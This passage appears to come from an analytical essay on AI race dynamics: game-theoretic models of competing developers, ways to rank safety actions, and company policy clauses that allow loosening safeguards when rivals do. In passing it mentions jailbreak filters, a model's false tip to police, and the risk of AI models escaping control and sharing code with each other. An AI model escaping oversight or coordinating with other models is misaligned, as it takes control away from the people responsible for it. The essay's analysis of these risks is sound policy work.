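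Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Having fewer teams usually reduces it too, but not if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own skill. For example, when enmity (e) is 1 and the importance of skill (μ) is 10, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because the winner among five teams is less likely to have low skill.

Many confidence-building measures reveal how capable a rival is, which can raise the risk. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can also hinder trust, which is one of their ways to reduce enmity. In the table, for two teams with μ = 2, making capabilities public raises the risk from 33% to 42% if enmity stays at 1, but lowers it to 23% if the exchange also halves enmity. A developer can avoid much of the problem by disclosing its safeguards in detail and its capabilities only in outline.

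### What later models changed

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its model has a "decisiveness" parameter that sets how much a small lead in performance improves the odds of winning. When decisiveness is infinite, the model's public-information race becomes the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

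When luck also affects who wins, public information is more dangerous than private information only if decisiveness is high. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two at a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a team in an even race can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by giving up a tenth of the safety scale. If cutting corners raises the chance by less than that, it is safer for the teams to know their relative positions, because a team that is far behind can stop risking safety for a chance to win.

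Emery-Xu and colleagues use the "missile gap" as a historical example. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information might have prevented the race. They chose the case to illustrate their model, so it is weak evidence that the model is right. A public success can also start a race, as the Soviet satellite Sputnik did.

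They also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When the loser's precautions matter too, as they do with independent accidents, both sides take fewer precautions, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but controls a smaller share of the danger.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models rival states that can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety while it is behind, and the danger falls when it draws level. A leader that slows down for safety narrows the gap, so its delay could reduce the danger from a very hostile, fairly capable rival but increase the danger from a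 less hostile or less capable one.

All these models leave out most of what real companies do. They have two or a few identical players, and most describe governments. They are useful for finding which facts could reverse a conclusion, but they can't supply the number for the third row of the four-part estimate.

### When caution spreads and when it backfires

In an assurance game, visible caution makes a rival more careful by raising its trust. A second, weaker reason for developers to match each other's caution is that, if accidents are independent, each developer's caution reduces the total risk more when the others are careful. If a rival's risk of causing a disaster is 50%, halving one's own risk from 2% to 1% lowers the total risk by only 0.5 percentage points, because half the time the rival would cause a disaster anyway. If the rival's risk is 10%, the same effort lowers the total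 by 0.9 points. When the risks are low, this difference is tiny.

To quantify the response, Gan models three laboratories racing through the period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing human scientists. Each laboratory uses half its computing power to make its models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The 75% figure is an assumption taken from a published scenario, so comparisons between the model's results matter more than the absolute levels of risk.

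If one laboratory cuts its capability research almost to zero and the other two don't change theirs, the risk is about 61% under Gan's formulas. But the other two would also cut their capability research, from 50% of their computing power to 35%, which lowers the risk slightly, to 57%. A rule that held all three to the same low level would lower the risk to 6%, and one laboratory's restraint achieves only 27% of the reduction that this rule would.

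Rivals can also respond by speeding up. When one laboratory slows down, each of the others becomes more likely to win, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe and more reason to be cautious. But as its chance of winning gets closer to one half, each month it gains also raises that chance by more, which is a reason to speed up. For N laboratories moving at similar speeds, Gan finds that a small act of restraint makes rivals slow down if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each keeps regardless. The threshold is zero with two laboratories, so the rival always slows down, but it rises to 3 with three laboratories and 8 with four. Restraint is therefore more likely to backfire when there are more laboratories or when the prize is smaller relative to what each keeps regardless.

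Free-riding can cancel out a contribution. Say two companies staff a joint testing centre, and each thinks ten testers are enough. If one sends six, the other sends four. If the first sends eight instead, the other sends two, and the centre still has ten. In Varian's version of this problem, the company that cares more does all the work. Letting the companies choose in turn can make things worse, since the first to choose can contribute nothing and leave all the work to the other.

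Safety improvements can also encourage people to take more risks, as drivers may go faster in safer cars. Suppose a developer sells a model with a 4% chance of causing a disaster and holds back its strongest model because that one has a 20% chance. If a new safety technique halves the stronger model's risk, the developer may decide that 10% is low enough to release it, which raises the risk of disaster from 4% to 10%. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that this effect can shrink or even reverse the benefit of making a technology safer when competitors are not yet using its riskiest forms.

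In Gan's model, faster racing cancels only part of the benefit of better safety research. If safety research became 25% more productive and laboratories kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they race faster in response, it falls only to 66%. That is still a worthwhile gain, so a developer that publishes safety research has reason to continue, though it should expect a smaller benefit. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which presents an interactive model by Trager and colleagues, likewise describes safety research as potentially very important, but says it may not be enough without attention to how developers use it.

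*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* found that human players chose unsafe development more often when they were behind in the race. A leader that slows down may therefore make its rival more careful by letting it catch up. But once the leader falls behind, its own managers will be more tempted to cut corners.

Even a rival that wants to stop may prefer to stop second. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each take time to notice when the other has stopped, and that each suspect the other may never stop. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. If trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. In that case, improving monitoring can do harm at first, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped has less reason to stop first. Very fast detection restores the incentive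 to stop.

A developer can sometimes get the response it wants by offering something in return. In *The IAEA Solution*, the leader shares technical discoveries with a laggard that agrees to stay away from one kind of technology. Such a pact can sometimes hold without anyone to enforce it, but when the rewards for leading are high, whether it holds depends on how far ahead the leader is.

### Overlapping risks

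The formula for R treats accidents as independent, but developers use similar methods and may share flaws. For example, the risks could still be 2% and 10%, with 1 percentage point of each coming from the same flaw in a training method both developers use. If that flaw causes an accident at one developer, it causes the same accident at the other. Total risk is then 10.9% instead of 11.8%.

If the careful developer fixes the flaw only in its own model, its own risk falls by half, but total risk stays at 10.9% because the accident still happens at the rival. If it publishes the fix and the rival uses it, total risk falls to about 10.0%. Developers therefore have more reason to share a fix when their models have the same flaw.

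In *Racing to Ruin*, disaster strikes when the leading firm crosses some unknown level of capability, so a firm slightly behind the leader adds no danger of its own. Its caution directly reduces the risk only if it was about to take the lead. A delay by the leader helps only until the other firm reaches the same level. A developer that fears this kind of disaster should use a delay to produce something lasting, such as a safety technique that the next firm can apply when it reaches that level.

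The formula also treats two accidents as no worse than one. This is reasonable for a catastrophe that ends the race, but not for survivable incidents that each do separate damage. For those, the expected number of accidents is a better measure. By that measure, halving one's own risk prevents 0.01 accidents and lowering a rival's risk from 10% to 8% prevents 0.02, so sharing is better if the rival is more than 50% likely to adopt what is shared.

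### Unknown probabilities

Nobody knows whether a developer's yearly risk of a serious accident is 2%, 0.2% or 20%. Fortunately, some choices depend very little on the level. Let a be the cut in one's own risk and b the cut in the rival's if it adopts the practice. Sharing wins when the chance of adoption is above

a(1 − r_rival) / b(1 − r_own)

which is close to a/b when both risks are small. If every risk in the original example were ten times lower, the threshold would move only from 46% to 50%. The developer needs to know roughly how the two reductions compare, and can be badly wrong about how dangerous AI is.

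Whether either action justifies a month's delay depends on the level of risk, and a tenfold error in that level produces a tenfold error in the benefit. The assumed level can also change the explanation of why laboratories race. Gan asks how much of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule comes from the contest for the prize, and how much comes from each laboratory ignoring the danger it creates for the others. Averaged over the two ways of separating these causes, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference if full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and 44% if the chance is 25%. If the chance is below about 12%, the model cannot produce the race Gan assumes, however strong the contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though for less extreme conditions than full-speed development.

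A range reflects the uncertainty here better than a single figure. If one action ranks first at both ends of a plausible range, the developer can choose it without settling on an exact figure. If the ranking changes within the range, the developer has learned which number needs more research.

### Self-serving estimates

The most dangerous inputs are the ones a company would like to believe. A developer that rates its own risk at 2% and its rival's at 10% can conclude that losing any ground to the rival endangers the world, so it should release its next model quickly. The rival may have made the same calculation with the names reversed, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

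The developer can test its plan by swapping the two risk estimates. If its own risk is 10% and the rival's is 2%, halving its own risk lowers the combined risk by 4.9 percentage points. Sharing a practice that cuts the rival's risk by a fifth, as before, lowers the combined risk by less than 0.4 points. Losing customers to the rival would now make everyone safer. If a plan looks good only when the developer assumes it is the more careful company, the developer needs evidence for that assumption from someone else, such as an outside evaluator who has worked inside both companies.

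Estimates of how rivals will respond are just as easy to skew, because a manager who dislikes a delay can always predict that rivals will exploit it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing itself makes opponents more likely to race, so an estimate should include how rivals would react to going fast as well as to slowing down. A developer could also write down its prediction before each decision, for instance that a two-week delay will lead a named rival to release earlier, and compare it with what the rival does. After several decisions, its board would have some idea of whether managers' warnings about rivals tend to come true.

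## Ranking practical actions under a limited budget

A developer can rarely take every safety action that would lower the total risk. Staff time, computing power and willingness to delay are all limited, and the company's safety team usually controls only a little of each.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team of ten has 40 person-weeks to spend next month. One big project would use all 40 and lower the total risk by 0.6 percentage points. Four smaller projects would use ten weeks each and lower it by 0.2 points each, or 0.8 in total. A team that ranks projects by total benefit would pick the big one and reduce risk less than a team that ranks them by benefit per week. Ranking by benefit per week doesn't work when actions draw on different budgets. For example, postponing a release takes hardly any of the team's time but requires the agreement of the company's leaders.

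Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagines ten employees who are very worried about catastrophic risk, at a company that says it cares about the risk but does little about it. If the company has a thousand researchers, the ten employees' equal share of its computing power would be 1%. Shlegeris allows them 3%, arguing that much of what they want to do, such as monitoring how staff use the models, is easy to defend on other grounds. One critic thought he had greatly overestimated their influence. Either way, they can't delay a release, so they need measures that don't make their colleagues' work harder.

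### Karnofsky's deployment problem

Karnofsky (2022), in *Racing through a minefield*, asks what a company should do when it is close to building extremely powerful AI and can't tell whether that AI is safe. If the company moves too fast, it may cause a catastrophe. If it moves too slowly, a less careful developer may cause one instead. Karnofsky compares this to a race across a minefield in which one mine could endanger all the runners, and describes six kinds of action for a cautious developer:

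- **Alignment:** do more technical work on making AI behave as intended than customers would demand.
- **Threat assessment:** measure how dangerous the systems are and show other developers the evidence.
- **Avoiding races:** make deals with competitors, from sharing safety information to a merger.
- **Selective information sharing:** publish safety techniques, show evidence of dangerous abilities to fewer people, and keep the model's weights secret.
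- **Global monitoring:** help governments find and stop dangerous projects.
- **Defensive deployment:** release powerful systems once they are safe, so that they can, for example, repair security holes before a dangerous system exploits them.

The best choice depends on the developer's lead and on how dangerous its rivals are. A developer that is a year ahead, with a model it doesn't yet trust, can spend that time on alignment, security and deals. Once it trusts the model, it has a reason to hurry, because the model can help defend against systems from less careful developers. If a reckless rival is about to release something that no safe system could contain, the developer may do the most good by persuading governments to step in.

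In principle, a company should release a system when holding it back is riskier than releasing it. Karnofsky concedes that this is hard to judge and that companies will be biased towards thinking their own systems are safer.

Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, and he is married to its president. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he disagreed that most developers want to slow down and are only waiting for the others. He thinks too many of them don't believe in the risks or don't mind them, and that they would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. If he is right, few developers are playing an assurance game, and steps that build trust are less valuable than safety measures that take so little money and effort that even an unworried rival will copy them.

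His model for this is a farm animal campaign in which advocates asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. The pledges spread quickly because they were easy to make and the companies disliked the protests. He puts compliance at about 50%, perhaps more. AI safety measures may spread less easily, since protesters can't see whether a company monitors its internal models. His view of the race also serves to justify his employer's place in it, as he more or less acknowledges by declaring his ties. Rivals' favourable replies to Amodei's later call for a slowdown are only slight evidence against that view.

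### Preparing early

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) ranks safety measures for a responsible AI developer within a few months of the frontier. It assumes that AI will be able to automate AI research by early 2028 at the latest. Measures are scored by how much they improve safety relative to the resources they require, how useful they are to other developers, and how much they benefit from an early start. The highest-scoring kinds of work are warning people about the risks, preparing to use AI for safety research, and preparing extremely strong security.

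Emphasizing an early start greatly changes the ranking. If AI makes safety research ten times faster for eight months, a developer gets more than six years' worth of progress. But the developer will waste much of this help if it has no good way to check the AI's work. Strong security may require changes to buildings and chips, which can take years. A safety team might therefore do more good by preparing for later models than by making today's slightly safer.

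Clymer's most controversial advice is to build more capable models at nearly full speed, with safety work slowing the company by less than about 5%, until AI has roughly tripled the pace of AI software research. Clymer argues that systems before that point pose little extreme risk and that rivals wouldn't slow down in response. After that point, Clymer thinks the best outcome is a pause that the main developers agree on. If they won't agree, a company in the leading group should aim to automate its research safely, while one that is falling behind should spend heavily on safety before it loses its influence. Clymer holds the advice for these two cases only weakly.

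This advice quickly became dated. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, which isn't quite the measure Clymer has in mind but suggests that the leading developers may be near the end of the full-speed period. Political support for slowing down has also grown since early 2025. And the plan is easy to misuse, because any developer can decide that it is the responsible one and that it isn't time to slow down yet.

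### Stein-Perlman's list, two years later

*What AI companies should do* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) lists actions that a responsible developer should take even if its rivals do nothing. Some look cheap, such as publishing safety research, letting staff discuss the risks, and deciding in advance how to respond to warning signs.

Readers also disagreed about how much transparency burdens a company. One argued that a company already collects most of what it would report to a government, and that whistleblower channels are easy to maintain. Another replied that the main risks are leaks, bad publicity, and later trouble if an inspector disagrees with the company. Events in 2026 support the second reader. Anthropic needed little staff time to tell the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip, but it received a public rebuke.

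The most expensive item is security strong enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model. Stein-Perlman asks only that companies be able to start operating this way within about three months. As an example of acceptable terms, he suggests spending $10 billion on setup and another $10 billion a year, and slowing research by 75%. The first $10 billion is about an eighth of Anthropic's annualized revenue. The slowdown would probably hurt more, so it makes sense to prepare now and wait to operate this way until the danger justifies it.

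Companies have since adopted parts of the list:

| Item on the 2024 list | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Show risk assessments to outside auditors, who publish a summary | METR did this at Anthropic in 2026, and OpenAI has agreed to assessments of selected models |
| Share safety research | OpenAI warned other developers in 2025 about penalising a model's written reasoning |
| Prevent misuse | Anthropic built classifiers that make jailbreaks harder, but overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months |
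| Set responses to warning signs in advance | Thirteen organisations had safety frameworks by October 2025, but Anthropic later dropped its promise to pause unilaterally |
| Let staff share their views | More than a thousand employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed say their colleagues are now afraid to speak |
| Be ready for extreme security | Outsiders can't easily tell, because companies have good reason to keep the details secret |

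Companies seem to have made the most progress on items they could adopt in a mild form. The list may have contributed little to that progress, since Stein-Perlman says that almost none of it is original and governments were asking for some of the same things.

### Saunders's limits on risky decisions

All these approaches depend on somebody inside the company judging the consequences well. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, doubts that anyone can. Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, and argues that people who simply choose the action with the best expected results may be misinformed, or may have absorbed their colleagues' biases without noticing. Eight principles are supposed to protect them. In brief:

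- Seek the broadest legitimate authority for a dangerous decision, and include people who have no financial stake in it.
- Don't impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence that the benefits are greater.
- When racing, write down the conditions for stopping.
- Keep checking how close the rivals really are.
- Compare the harm of a rival's victory with the danger of the race itself.
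- Seriously try the alternatives, including negotiation.
- Don't give power to people or institutions that nobody can hold to account.
- Notice when it has become impossible to follow these principles. The safest response is usually to leave.

Saunders also ranks kinds of evidence that a system is safe. Mathematical proof would be best, but nobody knows how to produce it for AI. An argument that no independent person has examined is near the bottom, just above a general feeling that the system is probably fine. Saunders considers it unacceptable, where a catastrophe is possible, for a developer to train away dangerous behaviour without understanding its cause, because the system may have many similar faults.

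Saunders thinks benefits of 1.1 times the costs would not justify a serious risk, though ten times might. The wide margin allows for mistakes in the estimates. A critic objected that this standard would cripple most honest developers, and Saunders later preferred something like a 95% chance that the action does more good than harm. That is easier to meet, but the company still has to estimate the probability, and its staff may be no better at that than at estimating the benefits.

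A case at OpenAI shows why a firm rule can be useful. The first draft of its safety framework didn't say whether the company would release a model it had rated a "Critical" danger. A senior executive asked staff whether they couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued for a commitment not to release such models unless OpenAI could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted it. Without this rule, each such release would have depended on whether someone could make a persuasive case for it at the time.

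The manager in the earlier example wants two more weeks for outsiders to attack a new filter. A company that ranks its options asks whether those two weeks would do more good than anything else it could do with the time. A company that follows Saunders's principles asks whether its evidence is good enough to release the model today, and waits if it isn't. A developer can use both methods by ruling out the unacceptable options and then ranking the rest. The methods conflict when waiting would let a more reckless company get ahead. Saunders is more afraid of the harm done by acting, while Karnofsky worries about the harm from both acting and waiting, and I don't think either has shown which fear is more realistic.

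### Five candidate actions

The table compares five actions for a developer in the leading group. The ratings are rough judgements, and the direct effect again leaves out any response from rivals.

| Action | Cost | Direct effect | Chance of being copied | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a test method | Low: the test exists and staff only have to write it up | Low: the developer already uses it | High: rivals can use it free and without permission | Low: nobody can take back a published method |
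| Give an evaluator deeper access | Medium: it takes staff time and puts secrets at risk | Medium: outsiders find mistakes, and preparing records for them can reveal others | Medium: OpenAI followed Anthropic's pledge, but with limits on access | Medium: access can end, but evaluators remember what they saw |
| Report an incident to rivals | Low in staff time, though a lawsuit could make it high | Low: the developer can fix its own fault without telling anyone | Medium: rivals will gladly check for the fault, but may not report their own | Low: rivals can't forget the report |
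| Delay a release by a month | High: the developer loses sales and a month of its lead | Medium: testers may find a serious fault, but an idle month achieves little | Low: rivals can win customers by going ahead | Medium: the developer can end the delay at any time, but can't recover the lost month |
| Fund shared research | Medium: the developer can choose the amount, but good researchers are scarce | Low at first: results may take years | High if the research produces a cheap method, otherwise low | Medium: funding can stop, but unfinished work may be wasted |

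The order in which a developer should take these actions depends on its position:

| Priority | Leader | Close follower | Open-model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deeper access | Test method | Delay |
| 2 | Incident report | Incident report | Deeper access |
| 3 | Delay | Deeper access | Shared research |
| 4 | Test method | Shared research | Test method |
| 5 | Shared research | Delay | Incident report |

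A leading developer's models have abilities that no other models have, so an evaluator inside the company can discover dangers that no one could find elsewhere. The leader will also tend to encounter new kinds of accidents first, and its reports can warn everyone behind it. Delaying a release by a month is worth more for a leader than for a follower, because no one else is selling an equally capable model in the meantime and the leader has some time to spare.

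Delaying a release usually ranks last for a developer close behind the leader. Customers and criminals can already use the leader's model, so holding back a similar one prevents less harm. The follower can still influence the whole industry cheaply by publishing a good test. But if the leader's safeguards are strong and the follower's are weak, delay ranks first, because releasing the follower's model would give criminals an easier option.

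Reversibility matters most to an open-model developer because the month before release is its last chance to fix a fault. The developer should also let an evaluator try to strip out the safeguards, since users will try too. Shared research ranks higher for open developers than for others because they badly need safeguards that survive alteration. Incident reports come last because the developer will often hear of an accident from somebody else. If an equally capable open model is already available, a delay achieves much less. For a model with truly dangerous abilities, Stein-Perlman's list would rule out publishing the weights at all.

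A developer often doesn't know which column it belongs in. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, may not know when they are this close. Deeper access is in the top three in every column, so it is a sensible choice for an unsure developer. Agreeing on the terms can take a long time, which is another reason to begin before a dangerous model is ready. A safety team without the authority to let evaluators in could start by writing up a test it already runs.

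## When a rival's lower safeguards are used to justify lowering one's own

Safety work includes keeping existing safeguards in place. If a rival sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a developer may wonder whether its own still achieve anything. Several leading companies have policies that let them treat a rival's conduct as a reason to relax their own safeguards.

### What to compare a model with

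Absolute risk is the total amount of risk, and marginal risk is the amount a model adds to a stated baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would bring the yearly chance of a successful biological attack to 4.0%. The marginal risk then depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Chance of an attack in that world | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 1.0% | 3.0 points |
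| The models of an earlier date, such as 2023 | 1.2% | 2.8 points |
| The company's own last model | 2.5% | 1.5 points |
| A rival's equally capable model, already on sale | 3.9% | 0.1 points |

Marginal risk is popular because absolute risk is hard to measure. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, that catastrophes are rare and that there is little evidence from which to estimate their probability. They consider marginal risk a sensible measure in general. European transport regulators use something similar when they require a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones.

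A competitor is an unusual baseline for safety, though. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Biologists sometimes argue that one more laboratory adds little risk if others already handle the same virus, but they work under strict official oversight.

A competitor baseline rises with every dangerous release, whereas a baseline of a world without AI, or with only the models of 2023, stays the same. Against a competitor baseline, forty releases that each add 0.1 points would add four points in total without any of them looking serious.

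One company can use more than one baseline. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines dangerous misuse capabilities relative to a world without generative AI, but lets the company consider rivals' models when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

### The clauses in company policies

Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

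The evidence is much stronger for some of the six than for others. Amazon asks whether its model helps attackers more than published research or existing tools would, a baseline that may or may not include rival models. Microsoft explicitly includes openly available models in its comparison. Meta treats a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that particular model. Read literally, this test could mean that neither of two equally dangerous models counts as critical, because the scenario could happen with the other, though Meta has not explained how it applies the test.

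Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tied their safeguards more directly to those of other developers. Anthropic's 2023 policy had allowed this only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024, Google DeepMind added a competitor provision in February 2025, and OpenAI added one that April.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | OpenAI, since April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 version |
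|---|---|---|---|
| What the rival has done | Passed a danger threshold, or come close, without equivalent safeguards, and so put the world at serious risk | Developed or released a model with "High" or "Critical" capability without comparable safeguards | Offered a similarly capable model to the public with weaker safeguards |
| What the company may do | Lower its required safeguards | Adjust its required safeguards for that capability | Count the rival's model as a reason to accept its own remaining risk |
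| Conditions | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate | Rigorously confirm the facts, judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to support this | Weigh the comparison with other factors, such as how well the safeguards work and how many people will have access |

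OpenAI set itself the strictest conditions for lowering safeguards in response to a rival. Google DeepMind's provision is the loosest, but it is only one consideration in a wider assessment and does not by itself permit lower safeguards.

### Which versions apply in December 2026

Anthropic dropped its clause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. The current version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and treats competitors quite differently.

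The clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is still in effect. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was preparing a new version of the framework because it considered the original obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September, it used the existing framework to rate Astra its first model with "Critical" cyber capability, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. It had not published the new version by early December, so it could consider using the clause for Astra if a rival released an equally skilled hacking model with weak safeguards.

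Google DeepMind's current framework, dated 17 April 2026, no longer includes the broad statement from February 2025 that the company's adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. But it still allows comparisons with rivals for safeguards against misuse and for security that protects model weights from theft.

### Anthropic's "Commitments Related to Competitors"

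In an appendix to its 2026 policy, Anthropic describes three situations in which it would have to do more because of where its competitors stand. Two concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at up to about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. METR estimates that Anthropic's own progress has roughly doubled in speed, so such models may be close.

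If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a two-month lead might produce two months of caution.

Anthropic must match or exceed its competitors' overall level of risk reduction, and delay if necessary, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained.

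If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and could adopt it for the same effort or less, it must make a significant effort to match or exceed that safeguard, but does not have to delay anything. This rule applies to all models and could spread good practice without requiring the whole industry to agree.

The appendix leaves out the most likely situation, in which Anthropic is level with several competitors and at least one is careless. Anthropic then has no lead to give up, and because one competitor is careless, it has no duty to match the others. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not promise to. It also admits it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

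Separate rules apply if Anthropic finds that the industry's absolute risk is high but justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk. Its risk report must then compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and list what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve it.

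### The case for relaxing

A safeguard that prevents no harm has drawbacks and no benefit. Suppose 100 criminals want help with a biological weapon, and a rival offers an equally capable model without a filter. If they all know about the rival's model and can easily use it, a filter on another company's model stops none of them. The filter still takes engineers' time and computing power, and it will sometimes block a vaccine researcher's request. The company could do more good by spending the same effort on detecting outbreaks.

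The argument for lowering safeguards is strongest when the rival's model is openly available. A thief gains little by stealing a model's weights if anyone can download an equally dangerous set. According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice appears to allow this comparison for security against theft, but it is less clear whether the code allows it for other safeguards.

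Keeping the safeguard can make things worse if it drives customers to the careless company, which then earns more money to build its next model. Anthropic similarly argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

There is also a case for writing the exception down. A company that expects to relax its safeguards under pressure may otherwise promise very little or quietly break its promise. If it states its conditions for doing so in advance, outsiders can at least check whether it met them.

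This justification depends on the claim that the safeguard changes nothing. To establish that, a company would have to judge the rival's capability and safeguards, and show that total risk would not rise. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how companies would do any of this.

### Judging the rival's model and safeguards

Developers have trouble judging the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having determined whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. It would have less information about a competitor's model. A company's public claims may exaggerate what its model can do, or rest on tests that others can't compare with their own. If a developer overestimates a rival's model, it may lower its own safeguards in response to a danger that doesn't exist.

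A rival's safeguards are easy to underestimate because many are invisible from outside. A tester may get a dangerous answer from a rival's model without knowing that the rival would flag the account and ban it an hour later. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods, so the absence of a familiar filter is weak evidence of lower protection. Cross-evaluation can show more, but even the 2025 exercise mostly tested how the models behaved with some outer safeguards relaxed.

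Moderate error rates can make decisions to relax safeguards very unreliable. Suppose a company makes 100 comparisons, and in 20 of them the rival's model really is as capable and less protected. The company correctly identifies 90% of these cases, or 18, but reaches the same finding in 15% of the other 80, or 12. It therefore concludes 30 times that it may relax its safeguards, and 12 of those conclusions, or 40%, are wrong. If commercial pressure raises the rate of false findings from 15% to 30%, the share of wrong conclusions rises to 57%.

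### Whether total risk stays the same

Even if the company is right about its rival, relaxing leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only under certain conditions. Williams and colleagues name three, and say there may be others:

- **Awareness:** criminals know that the rival's model will help them. Some may instead try a famous model that is less capable, and succeed only if its owner relaxes.
- **Easy switching:** criminals can move to the rival's model with little trouble. This is usually true, but running an open model may take hardware and skill that some of them lack.
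- **No combined use:** two weakly protected models are no more useful together than one. In practice, one might be better at planning an attack and the other at fixing the attacker's mistakes.

They consider the first two conditions questionable and the last one unlikely to hold.

In the earlier example of 100 criminals and two equally capable models, safeguards failed 5% of the time on one model and 30% on the other, and 25 criminals succeeded. If the careful developer relaxed its safeguards to the rival's 30% failure rate, 30 criminals would succeed. The five extra successes would all come from the 20 criminals who use the careful developer's model out of habit and never switch.

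Accidents are different because the victims aren't looking for the most dangerous model, so a rival's lower safeguards don't make a company's own safeguards less useful. Suppose two companies have 50 million users each, and bad medical advice from their models seriously harms one user in a million per year with a safeguard and five in a million without it. If the rival drops its safeguard, its model harms 250 people a year, while the careful company's model still harms 50. If the careful company then drops its safeguard too, the total rises from 300 to 500. The exception is users who would leave for the rival if the company kept its safeguard, since they would face the higher risk either way.

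The argument for relaxing safeguards is even weaker for loss of control. If a rival's model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control and a careful company's model has a 0.1% chance, the formula for combined risk gives about 1.1%. If the careful company relaxed its safeguards to the rival's level, the total would rise to about 2%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which would make them harder to control than a single model.

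Google DeepMind makes a similar distinction. It lists rivals' models as a factor in judging safeguards against misuse, but not in judging safeguards against a misaligned model, where it looks at the model's own tendencies instead. It still allows comparisons with rivals when deciding how well to protect such a model's weights. OpenAI's clause covers every capability its framework tracks, with no such distinction.

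### Sudden and gradual erosion

Standards can fall suddenly when one company abandons them and the others follow. If four companies have filters that each fail 5% of the time, and 25 criminals stick with each company's model, five of the 100 criminals succeed. If one company weakens its filter until it fails 45% of the time, 15 succeed. If the other three match it, 45 do. The first company added 10 successes and the other three added 30, though each of the three can say it only followed the market. The competitor clauses assume that all the criminals can switch freely, in which case the first company would have caused the whole increase by itself.

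Gradual erosion doesn't need a defector. Suppose the four companies again start at 5%, and each considers one extra success out of 100 too small to matter. Company A wrongly concludes that B's filter fails 9% of the time, because it can't see how B monitors accounts, and relaxes its own filter to that level. The others then respond to A:

| Decision | Failure rate of that company's filter | Criminals who succeed, out of 100 |
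|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% at all four | 5 |
| A relaxes by mistake | 9% | 6 |
| B matches A | 9% | 7 |
| C matches A and B | 9% | 8 |
| D matches the rest | 9% | 9 |
| A similar mistake starts a second round | 13% at all four | 13 |

Eight decisions each added one success, raising the total from 5 to 13. B, C and D even judged their rivals correctly in the first round. Because each company measured the change only from the latest situation, none had to justify the whole increase.

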